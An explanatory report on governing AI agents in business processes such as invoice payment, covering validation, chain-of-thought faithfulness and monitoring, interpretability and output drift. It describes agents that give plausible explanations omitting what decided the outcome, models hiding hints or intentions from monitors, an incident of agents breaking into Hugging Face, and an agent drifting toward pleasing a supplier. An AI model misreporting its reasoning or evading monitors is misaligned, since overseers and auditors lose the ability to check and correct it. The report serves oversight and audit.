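# Governing generative-AI business processes: opaque reasoning, drift and interacting agents

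## Generative-AI business processes and what it means to govern them

A business process is a set of coordinated activities by which an organisation reaches a goal, such as paying a supplier, granting a refund or deciding on a loan. Companies have automated parts of such processes for decades, mostly with software that follows rules written in advance. They now also use generative AI for parts of the work, chiefly large language models, which have learned from very large amounts of text to produce further text. These models can deal with an email or a scanned contract that no rule-writer anticipated. Some run as agents, which means that the model pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, for example querying a database or requesting a payment.

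Three properties make these processes hard to govern. Nobody can fully see the reasoning behind a result. The same input can produce different results on different runs, and behaviour shifts over time as vendors update their models and the data change. Agents that work together also affect one another in ways that checking each one alone would miss. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) lists opaque reasoning and model drift among the risks. COSO is a committee sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, and its general framework for internal control dates from 2013.

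### From scripts to agents

In a scripted workflow, a designer fixes every path in advance. A script for invoices might compare the quantities billed and ordered, pay if they match, and otherwise send the invoice to a clerk. Even if the script is badly designed, anyone can look up which branch produced a payment, and the same invoice always takes the same branch. Robotic process automation, in which software bots imitate a clerk's work on screen, works the same way. COSO notes that these bots may contain decision trees but do not learn or adapt.

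A language model can enter this arrangement in two ways. It can do the work inside one task, such as extracting the quantity and price from a scanned invoice, while the script still decides what happens next. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026), a design for adding agents to older workflow systems, treats this as the limited option because the control flow cannot adapt while a case is running. Alternatively, the model can choose the next step itself. Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* makes the same distinction between workflows, which run models and tools along predefined code paths, and agents, which direct their own steps and tool use.

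Suppose a supplier writes "40 cartons to follow next week" at the bottom of an invoice. A script with no rule for that note ignores it or stops. An agent can interpret the note, look up what the warehouse has received, and propose paying for the part that arrived. The agent is useful here because it can take steps nobody specified in advance, but that also makes its actions harder to check afterwards.

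The extra freedom is not always worth having. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest arrangement that works, and COSO tells organisations to ask first whether generative AI is the right tool, since deterministic automation is sometimes more reliable and less risky. A company whose suppliers all send structured electronic invoices may not need a model for this job. Most real cases will probably fall in between. The position paper *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) therefore argues for platforms that support a continuum from human-driven to fully autonomous processes.

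### One invoice, from arrival to payment

In a constructed example, a packaging supplier sends invoice 7731 for 240 cartons at $5 each, $1,200 in all. A first agent reads the invoice. A second matches it to the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy, and to the goods receipt, which records what the warehouse took in. A third proposes the payment. Payments above $1,000 need a person's approval, and ordinary code in the payment system enforces that limit.

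The trace of the case is the time-ordered record of what happened in it. For invoice 7731 it might contain the following.

| Time | Actor | Event | Recorded content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:02 | Mail system | Invoice arrives | Scanned invoice 7731 and sender's address |
| 09:00:05 | Reading agent | Model call | Model and prompt version; 240 cartons, $5 each, $1,200 |
| 09:00:08 | Reading agent | Handoff | Extracted fields go to the matching agent |
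| 09:00:11 | Matching agent | Tool call | Purchase order: 240 cartons at $5 |
| 09:00:13 | Matching agent | Tool call | Goods receipt: 240 cartons |
| 09:00:17 | Matching agent | Stated reasoning | "Price and quantity agree across all three documents." |
| 09:00:18 | Matching agent | Handoff | "Matched, $1,200" goes to the payment agent |
| 09:00:22 | Payment agent | Tool call | Payment proposal: $1,200 to the account on file |
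| 09:00:23 | Payment system | Rule | Amount above $1,000; payment waits for approval |
| 11:40:51 | Accounts manager | Approval | Name, time and decision |
| 11:41:02 | Payment system | Final result | $1,200 paid |

The events resemble those that *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) logs for a simulated coffee shop run by four agents. Some of the rows were bound to appear because the order of the three agents and the approval limit are fixed. Others record choices, such as the matching agent's decision to fetch the goods receipt. On another run, it might have stopped after the purchase order.

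The table does not show how the model turned three sets of figures into a sentence about them between 09:00:13 and 09:00:17. The trace records only the figures and the sentence.

### Governing, validating and monitoring

Governing a generative-AI business process means settling who may decide what (decision rights), what prevents or catches a wrong decision (controls), what record remains (evidence), and who answers for the result (accountability).

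The payment agent can propose a payment, but only a person may release one above $1,000. It is easy to forget that someone can also change that limit. COSO recommends separating the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve its outputs. In its example of an agent that automatically posts reconciled transactions, any change to the posting threshold requires approval from several parties, logged evidence and a sample of later cases to confirm accuracy. COSO also treats prompts as configuration, with a version history and a way to restore earlier versions. It recommends that each tool have a named owner with the authority to change it and responsibility for the results.

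The evidence needed depends on how people use the agents' work. COSO distinguishes two situations in financial reporting. If software matches entries to supporting documents and a manager approves the posting from the software's output alone, management is relying on the AI. The records behind that output (the prompt, configuration, model version and reasons for any sampling) must then meet the full standard of audit evidence. If a person redoes the match for some or all of the items, the requirements for the AI's records can be lower. The accounts manager who approved invoice 7731 at 11:40 could have done either. If she read only "Matched, $1,200" before approving it, her approval added little to the trace beyond her name.

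Validation means checking a particular item, such as a single payment or a new version of the matching agent, against a stated criterion before someone relies on it. Bank supervisors' guidance on model risk uses the word mainly for a review of a whole model. COSO starts from the premise that generative AI outputs are claims that need validation, because the systems can be confidently wrong. Monitoring means watching many cases over time for signs that something has changed.

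A case in COSO's guidance shows why an organisation needs to monitor overall results as well as validate individual outputs. An accounting team used generative AI to record expected expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When one supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the model missed the change and failed to record the monthly expense. Validating the recorded entries could not have revealed the missing one, but the team found the error when it compared actual with expected figures at month-end. COSO also warns that continuous monitoring may miss a gradual loss of accuracy, and recommends separate periodic tests on historical and hypothetical data.

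### Four things one might validate

Someone validating how invoice 7731 was handled can examine four things: the final output, the intermediate steps, the stated reasoning and the internal computation. The final output is the $1,200 payment, and an output check covers only that. The intermediate steps are the recorded events that led to the payment (documents fetched, tools called, tasks handed over), and a step check compares them with rules or expectations. The stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text in which a model sets out its thinking before or alongside an answer, and a reasoning check examines this text. The internal computation is the set of numerical operations inside the model that actually produced both the text and the actions, and examining it requires entirely different tools.

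Whether something counts as an output or a step depends on what is being reviewed. The payment proposal is the third agent's final output, but it is a step in the process as a whole.

One of these four can be sound while another is faulty. Suppose the matching agent never opens the goods receipt, but all 240 cartons happen to have arrived. The company owes $1,200 and pays $1,200, so an output check passes. The same omission on the next invoice could lead the company to pay for cartons that never came. In the opposite failure, which is just as ordinary, every recorded step follows the rules but the output is wrong. For example, a warehouse clerk types 240 when only 200 cartons arrived, the agents fetch every document and compare them correctly, the manager approves, and the company overpays by $200.

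An agent's stated reasoning can differ from the steps it took and from the resulting payment. The matching agent might compare all three documents and pass on the right amount, but falsely write that this supplier is exempt from receipt checks. Or, if the receipt does show 200 cartons, it might correctly write that the company owes $1,000 but send "$1,200" to the payment agent. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning would reject the first case, where the company paid what it owed, and accept the second.

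A fault in the model's internal computation may not show in the trace. Suppose the model outputs "matched" because the invoice's layout resembles thousands of earlier invoices that matched, without using the quantities. On invoice 7731 the quantities do agree, so the payment is right and the sentence about price and quantity is true. The agent also fetched the required documents. The trace is therefore identical to one from a model that compared the figures. The fault shows only when a familiar-looking invoice has a wrong quantity. Conversely, a model may compare the quantities correctly and then give the false explanation about an exemption.

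None of this shows how often such splits occur, but it does mean that a pass on one of the four does not guarantee a pass on the others. A company that validates only one is assuming that the others would pass too.

### Autonomy and control

Business process management, the discipline of designing, running and improving processes, developed around scripted processes, where the design was the main control. Agents weaken that control. In *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) assume that an organisation cannot fully control autonomous agents. They therefore add explicit goals for the agents to the process specification, and have the organisation set guardrails on the strategies agents use to pursue those goals.

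*Agentic Business Process Management* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025) reports what 22 practitioners from various industries think of using AI agents in business processes. The study used semi-structured interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, some in pairs or groups, and sorted the answers into themes. Participants expected gains in efficiency, data quality and compliance. They worried about bias from flawed training data, people relying on agents so much that their own judgement weakened, and decisions that nobody could explain or had authorised. They also raised cybersecurity and job losses.

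Most of the practical advice in the interviews was to vary oversight with the task and with how much the agent is trusted. Participants would let an agent prepare data unsupervised but wanted a person involved in critical decisions, and some suggested starting with simple tasks and giving the agent more freedom as trust grew. One participant would vary documentation in a similar way, recording only the decision for routine work but also how the agent reached it for complex work. The study's six recommendations are similar: clear business goals, legal and ethical guardrails, defined roles for people and agents, autonomy and documentation fitted to the organisation's needs, risk management, and a fallback if the agent fails.

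The study provides limited evidence. Ten of the 22 participants knew the term "agentic AI", and none reported practical experience with it, so their answers are expectations, often based on earlier automation such as software bots. The sample is also small and comes mainly from multinational companies. The study is good evidence of what practitioners want before they will trust an agent, but it doesn't show whether what they ask for would work. Participants who ask to see how an agent reached a decision also assume that the agent's account of it is true.

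*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a research manifesto by 18 authors from universities and companies, proposes managing the tension through "framed autonomy". An agent decides freely within a frame, which is a set of rules and restrictions that can be revised. Frames can be operational or normative. An operational frame lists the steps to take: fetch the purchase order, fetch the goods receipt, compare them, hand over. A normative frame states what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, for instance that no agent may propose payment for goods without a receipt. Under that rule, the matching agent may fetch the documents in either order or query the warehouse first.

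Under the operational frame, a step check treats any departure from the listed sequence as a deviation, even a harmless one. The normative frame allows the sequence to vary, but someone must then show from the trace that a receipt existed and covered the goods.

Where a frame is implemented also matters. In the manifesto's purchasing example, staff and agents can create and pay orders only through a central system, which enforces approval by a second person. Overall spending limits apply to the whole organisation, which may translate them into limits for individual agents. For invoice 7731, a $1,000 limit in the payment system's code would hold whatever the model did, while one that was only in the payment agent's instructions would hold only as long as the model followed them.

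The manifesto is a position paper that grew out of a research seminar and is not based on an experiment. It leaves open how to build the frames and lists the balance between delegation and control as an unsolved problem. It also describes a "responsibility gap", in which a bad outcome might trace back to the software developer, the organisation that set the frame, the model's provider, or the combined behaviour of several agents. The practitioners in the interviews saw responsibility as shared, but held that the organisation deploying the agents bears it in the end.

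Every check takes time and money, so an organisation in that position has to decide whether it is enough to check that the final result is right, or whether it should also validate the intermediate steps and stated reasoning that came before it.

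## What can and cannot be seen of a model's reasoning

Whether a model's stated reasoning is worth validating depends on how much of it a company can obtain and how far the company can trust it. "Opacity" covers several obstacles, some of which a better contract would remove. Others would remain even if the provider disclosed everything it had.

### Four kinds of opacity

Nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation. The model's developer can record the numbers in that computation, but they have no labels, and the developer can interpret only small parts of what they do.

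With stated reasoning, the obstacle is the provider's policy. The provider holds the text and may pass on a summary of it, or nothing.

The reasoning text that a customer receives may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the answer. Disclosing more of the text would not fix this, because the complete text could be unfaithful too.

A company that buys a finished agent from another firm may see even less. The analyst firm Forrester points out in *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* that such a buyer controls neither the agent's code nor its prompts, and that the agent may expose no plan, action or trajectory. The buyer receives claims about the agent's behaviour without evidence of what produces it. If the company in the invoice example rented its matching agent as a service, the trace for invoice 7731 might contain only "Matched,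 $1,200" from that agent. The company could find out that something had read the purchase order and the goods receipt only if its own databases logged who queried them.

### What providers return in late 2026

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives its business customers the raw chain of thought of its hosted models. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns it. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. Newer Claude models return an empty field by default, so a company that never changes the setting has no readable record of the reasoning. Each block of thinking also carries an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The company cannot read this copy, but its software sends it back on later turns so that the model can continue its work. The model may also skip thinking when a request is simple, which could include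 processing a routine invoice.

OpenAI does much the same. Through its developer interface, it reports how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the reasoning used and charges for them, but does not show them. Customers receive a summary only if they ask for one, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation.

The exception is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how software running its open-weight model gpt-oss should return the raw reasoning, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) had full reasoning from Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, Grok 3 Mini and gpt-oss-120b, but only summaries from three Claude 4.5 models.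 The study ran its monitor on the summaries anyway, because a company monitoring the Claude models in production would also see only summaries.

Providers withhold raw reasoning partly because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). The paper recommends raw access for qualified outsiders such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. This recommendation does not cover companies that only buy the service. Developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit evaluator, in a pilot assessment, and Google DeepMind has stated that it may grant access where a specific assurance purpose justifies it.

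In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) rank what an observer might see by its distance from the computation: the model's internal numbers, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation shown to a user. They warn that a summary may drop hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. For example, a matching agent might write "this receipt could belong to another order, but the amounts are close", and the summary might read "checked the receipt against the order", leaving out a doubt the accounts manager would want to know about. Li and colleagues do not measure this loss, since their experiments cover only internal numbers and raw text, but the possibility is a reason for caution about applying results from raw reasoning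 to what customers get.

A company can also have the agent write a justification for its records. This is additional output written for a reader, and it is the least direct evidence of the model's computation.

### Plausible, faithful and monitorable

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Readers cannot judge faithfulness from the explanation alone, because they would need to compare it with that process.

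Suppose a later invoice from the packaging supplier lists "heavy-duty cartons" where the purchase order has "double-wall cartons", and the matching agent must judge whether these are the same product. The supplier's covering email says that the purchasing manager has already agreed to the change. The agent marks the invoice as matched and writes, "Dimensions and price are identical, so both descriptions refer to the same product." An accounts manager would probably accept this explanation, and it may even be true. But suppose the agent refers the same invoice to a person when that line is removed from the email. In that case, the supplier's unverified claim decided the outcome. The agent's explanation is plausible but unfaithful because it omits that claim, and reading it carefully would not reveal the omission.

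Forrester gives a similar example in which an agent must escalate the choice of a vendor to a procurement manager. The agent truthfully reports that its preferred vendor has the lowest unit cost, the fastest delivery and an existing relationship with the company, but omits pending litigation and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably approves the choice, and the log shows a human approval.

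Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a model's reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. To detect this, researchers plant a cue that changes the answer and look for it in the explanation. The model may also need to write text to reach the answer, even though the text does not describe the underlying computation. To find out whether the model needs the text, researchers damage it and see whether the answer gets worse. Finally, the model may hide information in the choice and order of words, which is called steganography. To test for this, researchers reword the text while keeping its meaning and see whether performance drops. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer publishes results on a suite of tests that covers all three.

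Monitorability is a different property. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a given monitor, whether a person or another model, detects it from the reasoning or response more accurately than a simple baseline, on cases not used to set up the monitor. Monitorability therefore depends on both the behaviour and the monitor. The carton explanation is useless for detecting the influence of suppliers' emails. But if the agent had written "no receipt found, assuming the goods arrived", a monitor looking for skipped receipts could have caught that, whatever else the text left out.

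Li and colleagues argue that evidence for faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or vice versa. In one of their studies, they found some causal evidence that the stated reasoning reflected the model's computation, but a panel of AI judges, even with the reference answers, did no better at assigning the exact grade than always giving the most common one. In another, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer, but the reasoning was not verified to be faithful. A rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the reasoning text helped.

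### The hint experiments

Rerunning the carton invoice without the line in the email is a small version of the best-known experiments on faithfulness. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted a bias in the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the worked examples' answers in a positional pattern. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that the bias systematically influenced the models' answers and that their explanations did not mention it.

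Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, two multiple-choice tests on academic subjects. In the basic procedure, the researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint counts as having influenced it. The researcher keeps only these cases and checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%.

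That was the rate Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 39%. Young reports that the models' unfaithful explanations were also longer than the faithful ones, so a longer explanation is not a sign of a more faithful one. When training rewarded models for exploiting the hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Test results are easier to interpret when the hints point to wrong answers. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses only questions that the model gets right without a hint, so a switch to the hinted wrong answer is hard to attribute to ignorance. It also uses open-ended questions, because with only a few options a model can pick the hinted one by chance.

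Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, with hints that always favoured a wrong option. Of the 41,832 runs, 10,276 met the test for influence. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference, but the type of hint mattered a good deal.

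| Type of hint | What the model saw | Hint acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claim that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | Supposed opinion of a Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tag that appears to hold the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | Statement of the option the automated grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Answer supposedly obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% |
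| Visual pattern | Options reordered so that the favoured one comes first | Not compared; only 186 changed answers |

The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. This is a drawback for business use, where a model is more likely to be influenced by a supplier's confident claim or a note that the same invoice passed last month. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones in a test on 445 logic puzzles.

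The exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests three likely causes for the difference, namely more explicit hints, possible updates to the model since the earlier test, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition can change the rate considerably. Young's main method used a Claude model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of models. For sycophancy hints, the main method gave a rate of 53.9% and the second gave 97.3% on the same reasoning texts. The two methods can disagree because a model can easily mention the professor and then present its answer as its own conclusion.

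Young also reports that a rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression. Part of it may be brevity, since the prompt told the models to select one answer and a short reply has little room for an acknowledgement. Either way, a company that sees only the final answers misses most of the acknowledgements in the reasoning.

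### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these experiments measure the wrong thing. A written explanation of a few sentences has to leave out most of the model's vast computation, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete but still accurate about what it includes.

They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where the hint test classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those same explanations. One test replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. In many settings more than 20% of the unfaithful-classed explanations passed, and in one setting 60% did. Another test made the model unlearn single reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of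 the explanations they could evaluate contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

They also measured faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint when the model gets several attempts. If n attempts switched to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, faithful@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), averaged over the questions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if two of ten such attempts mention the hint, a draw of four includes at least one mention with probability 1 − 70/210, or about 67%. For Google's small Gemma model and the professor hint, the average came close to 90% at 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%.

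Some growth is automatic, since more draws always raise the chance of finding a mention if one exists. Zaman and Srivastava answer that the growth was uneven, and that extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markers. This suggests that some omissions are a matter of selection and others have a deeper cause.

The objection is right that an unmentioned hint does not prove the whole explanation false, but this does little to help the accounts manager. She has one explanation per invoice, perhaps only a summary, and she needed it to mention the line in the supplier's email. For her purposes, an explanation that omits the deciding factor is as bad as an unfaithful one. The damage tests also show only that the text contributed to the answer, and a misleading text can do that too.

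### Unfaithful text can still be useful

A monitor needs the reasoning text to contain signs of the behaviour it is looking for, not a complete account of the computation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues argue on this basis for monitoring as one component of oversight. As Zaman and Srivastava note, they also caution against relying on the text alone. Baker and colleagues (2025), in work that Young discusses, argue that reasoning may correlate with behaviour that matters for safety even when it fails to mirror the computation.

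Davies and Bearman are stricter and treat faithfulness as a condition for monitoring. The disagreement is partly about what a monitor should detect. If an agent writes down a plan to skip a control, a reader can catch it even if the rest of the text is a poor guide to the computation. But a reader will miss a subtle bias in a judgement, such as the email's effect on the carton decision, if the text omits the cause.

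How much the written reasoning reveals also depends on the task. A model that needs many written steps to solve a hard problem has to put some of the relevant information into the text, but it can settle an easy question without writing anything informative. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a related result from the MonitorBench benchmark, where monitors did worse when a planted cue affected mainly the final response than when an additional condition shaped the intermediate reasoning. In accounts payable, an error in a multi-stage discount calculation would probably leave more evidence in the text than a cue that sways a close yes-or-no decision.

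OpenAI has since measured monitoring directly, building on *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), which found that longer chains of thought tend to be easier to monitor. Davies and Bearman report that, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the safety documents OpenAI publishes with its models have compared monitors that see only the model's actions, only its reasoning, or both. This comparison matters to a company because a monitor that sees only actions is a form of step check. If reasoning adds nothing to a record of tool calls, the company has little reason to pay for monitoring it.

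In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stated afterwards that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running, but this is the developer's own judgement. Developers also monitor the raw text, so for a business customer who sees only summaries, such evidence shows only what might be possible with better access.

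Monitorability can also decline. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a model's reasoning during training may teach the model to hide its intentions while the behaviour continues. In September, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models but still found its reasoning legible and informative. A company that deploys a model has no control over how the provider trains the next version, so if it relies on reading the reasoning, it has to test that check again whenever the model changes.

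### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers examine a model's computation, rather than relying on the text it writes, to try to work out what its internal numbers represent and which of them cause its answers. Most companies cannot do this because they use hosted services, which do not return those numbers. Only a company that runs an open-weight model on machines it controls can record them.

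Li and colleagues' experiments give some idea of what such a company could learn. They had DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They then fed the model's reasoning back into it and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes text. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on these activations to tell whether the reasoning contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored from 0.84 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But classifiers given only the written text did about as well, so the probes may have picked up what the model was reading, which is not evidence of how it had originally reached its answer.

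To test for a causal effect, the researchers neutralised the part of the activations that the probe associated with identifying a vulnerability, then reran the tasks. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they neutralised random parts. This suggests a causal effect, but the difference in verdicts narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

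Their other study used factual questions with a hint from a supposed authority, much like the professor in Young's study. Seven analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism by which the hint changed the answer. Li and colleagues note that a mechanism may still exist, for instance one spread too widely through the model for these methods to find.

A company with its own open-weight matching agent could try to train a probe to flag invoices on which the agent probably did not compare quantities. It would need correctly labelled cases for training, and it should first check whether a classifier reading the text, or simply checking which documents the agent opened, would work just as well. The research cannot yet provide the reason the agent approved a particular invoice, which is what a reviewer would most like to have.

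### What the text is evidence of

An admission in the reasoning is worth following up because checking it takes little effort. If the agent writes that it found no receipt and will assume delivery, someone should hold the payment and investigate. The admission does not prove that the assumption affected the decision, because a model may mention a factor that had no effect on its answer. The hint experiments do not measure how often that happens.

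The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence, and how weak depends on the disclosure rate. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices, claims in suppliers' emails sway the agent on 100 of them, and the agent never reports such influence falsely. At a disclosure rate of 25%, the agent's reasoning leaves out the influence on 75 of those 100. If a reviewer picks an invoice with no admission, the chance that an email swayed the agent is 7.7% (75 in 975), compared with 10% before the reviewer reads anything. At a disclosure rate of 90%, the chance would fall to about 1.1%. A company seldom knows the rate for its own agent, task and type of influence, and Young's results vary too much to supply one.

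A company can check an agent's claims about the steps it took against other records. If an agent's reasoning includes a claim that it compared the invoice with the goods receipt, the record of tool calls will show whether it opened the receipt. The reasoning is then useful for finding the relevant evidence. There is usually no such record of why the agent decided as it did, so a company with a legal duty to explain a decision should be wary of copying the agent's account into its letter.

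A business can learn something about what causes an agent's decisions without access to its reasoning, by adapting the design of the hint experiments. It can take a sample of past invoices, remove the suppliers' claims from the emails, run the agent again with payments disabled, and count how many decisions change. One rerun per invoice is not enough, because the agent may decide differently even when the invoice is unchanged.

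## Output variation and drift over time

An unchanged agent may approve an invoice today and refer the same invoice to a person tomorrow. Such differences are called run-to-run variation. Drift is a change over time in how a system behaves on comparable cases. People use "drift" for both, and for several other things that need different remedies.

### Six things called drift

| What varies or changes | Example in the invoice process | Sign |
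|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | The matching agent approves an invoice on four runs and refers it on the fifth | Repeats within the same hour disagree, but the average over many repeats stays steady |
| Model version | The provider replaces the model behind the matching agent | Results on old test cases jump on a date when the company changed nothing |
| Incoming cases | Suppliers start billing quarterly | Live results shift while results on old test cases stay the same |
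| Prompts or tools | Someone rewords the matching instructions | The shift begins at an entry in the company's change log, and undoing the edit reverses it |
| Accumulated memory | The agent has stored a note that one supplier's missing cartons always turn up later | The agent decides the same invoice differently when its memory is empty |
| Goal within a long task | Over a long dispute, the agent starts trying to please the supplier | Early steps follow the instructions and later ones do not; a fresh start corrects it |

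A system may behave exactly as before while the cases it receives change, as in COSO's example of the supplier that moved to quarterly billing. Such a change is not drift in the strict sense, but it still matters to the company because the error rate rises either way.

Causes of drift often occur together. A team that upgrades its model usually rewrites some prompts in the same week, and then can't tell which change affected the results. The team can separate the effects by rerunning old cases with one change at a time, but only if it first knows how much the results vary when nothing changes.

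### Why identical inputs give different outputs

A model writes one token at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same text, but in practice the output often varies.

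*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this variation mainly to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can alter the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. Other customers' traffic therefore changes the last digits of the model's probabilities. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then builds on a different word.

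To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a count of distinct texts can greatly overstate how often the substance differs, and a company should instead count how often the decision changes.

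When the researchers fixed the order of the additions regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix made the server slower. A speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Only whoever runs the server can make this change, so customers of a hosted service usually can't. Even a model that always gives the same output for the same input may treat two invoices differently because one covering email contains an extra word.

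### Consistency in financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), Khatchadourian and Franco, both at IBM, measured how repeatable model outputs are on tasks resembling a finance department's work. They use "drift" to mean variation between runs. The study gave five models three tasks: answering questions from the annual filings of three large banks, writing client summaries in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. Outputs counted as consistent only if their text was identical.

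| Model | Filing questions, temperature 0 | Filing questions, temperature 0.2 | Client summaries, temperature 0 | Database queries, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 25% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

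The data are too thin to support Khatchadourian and Franco's conclusions that regulated work should go to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) and that inconsistency is built into very large ones. The study includes only one model with 120 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-120B, and its 12.5% score represents two runs out of 16. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical outputs from a model almost twice as large by changing the serving software, so how GPT-OSS-120B was run may explain its inconsistency better than its size does. The perfect scores are uncertain too, since 16 identical runs out of 16 are compatible with a true rate of about 81%.

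Four of the five models wrote identical database queries every time at temperature zero, while free-form answers from long filings varied most. A company can probably reduce variation by having the matching agent fill in a few fixed fields and using ordinary code to write any text.

Requiring identical text is also strict, since "The company owes $1,200" and "$1,200 is due" would count as different. The study therefore defines a second measure, which counts a difference only when the cited sources change or a figure moves by more than 5%. This is closer to what an auditor needs, although a 5% tolerance would let an invoice agent pay $1,250 on a $1,200 bill. Neither measure tests correctness, as the study acknowledges, so an agent that wrongly approves the same invoice 16 times would score 100%.

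### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, which measures both correctness and repeatability. It is the chance that k independent runs of the same case all succeed, averaged over the cases. Faithful@k, which Zaman and Srivastava used for explanations, requires only that at least one of k attempts succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of handling each case correctly, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

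To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each case n times, counts the c successes, and averages C(c, k)/C(n, k) over the cases. For pass^2, a case with nine successes in ten runs scores 36/45, or 80%.

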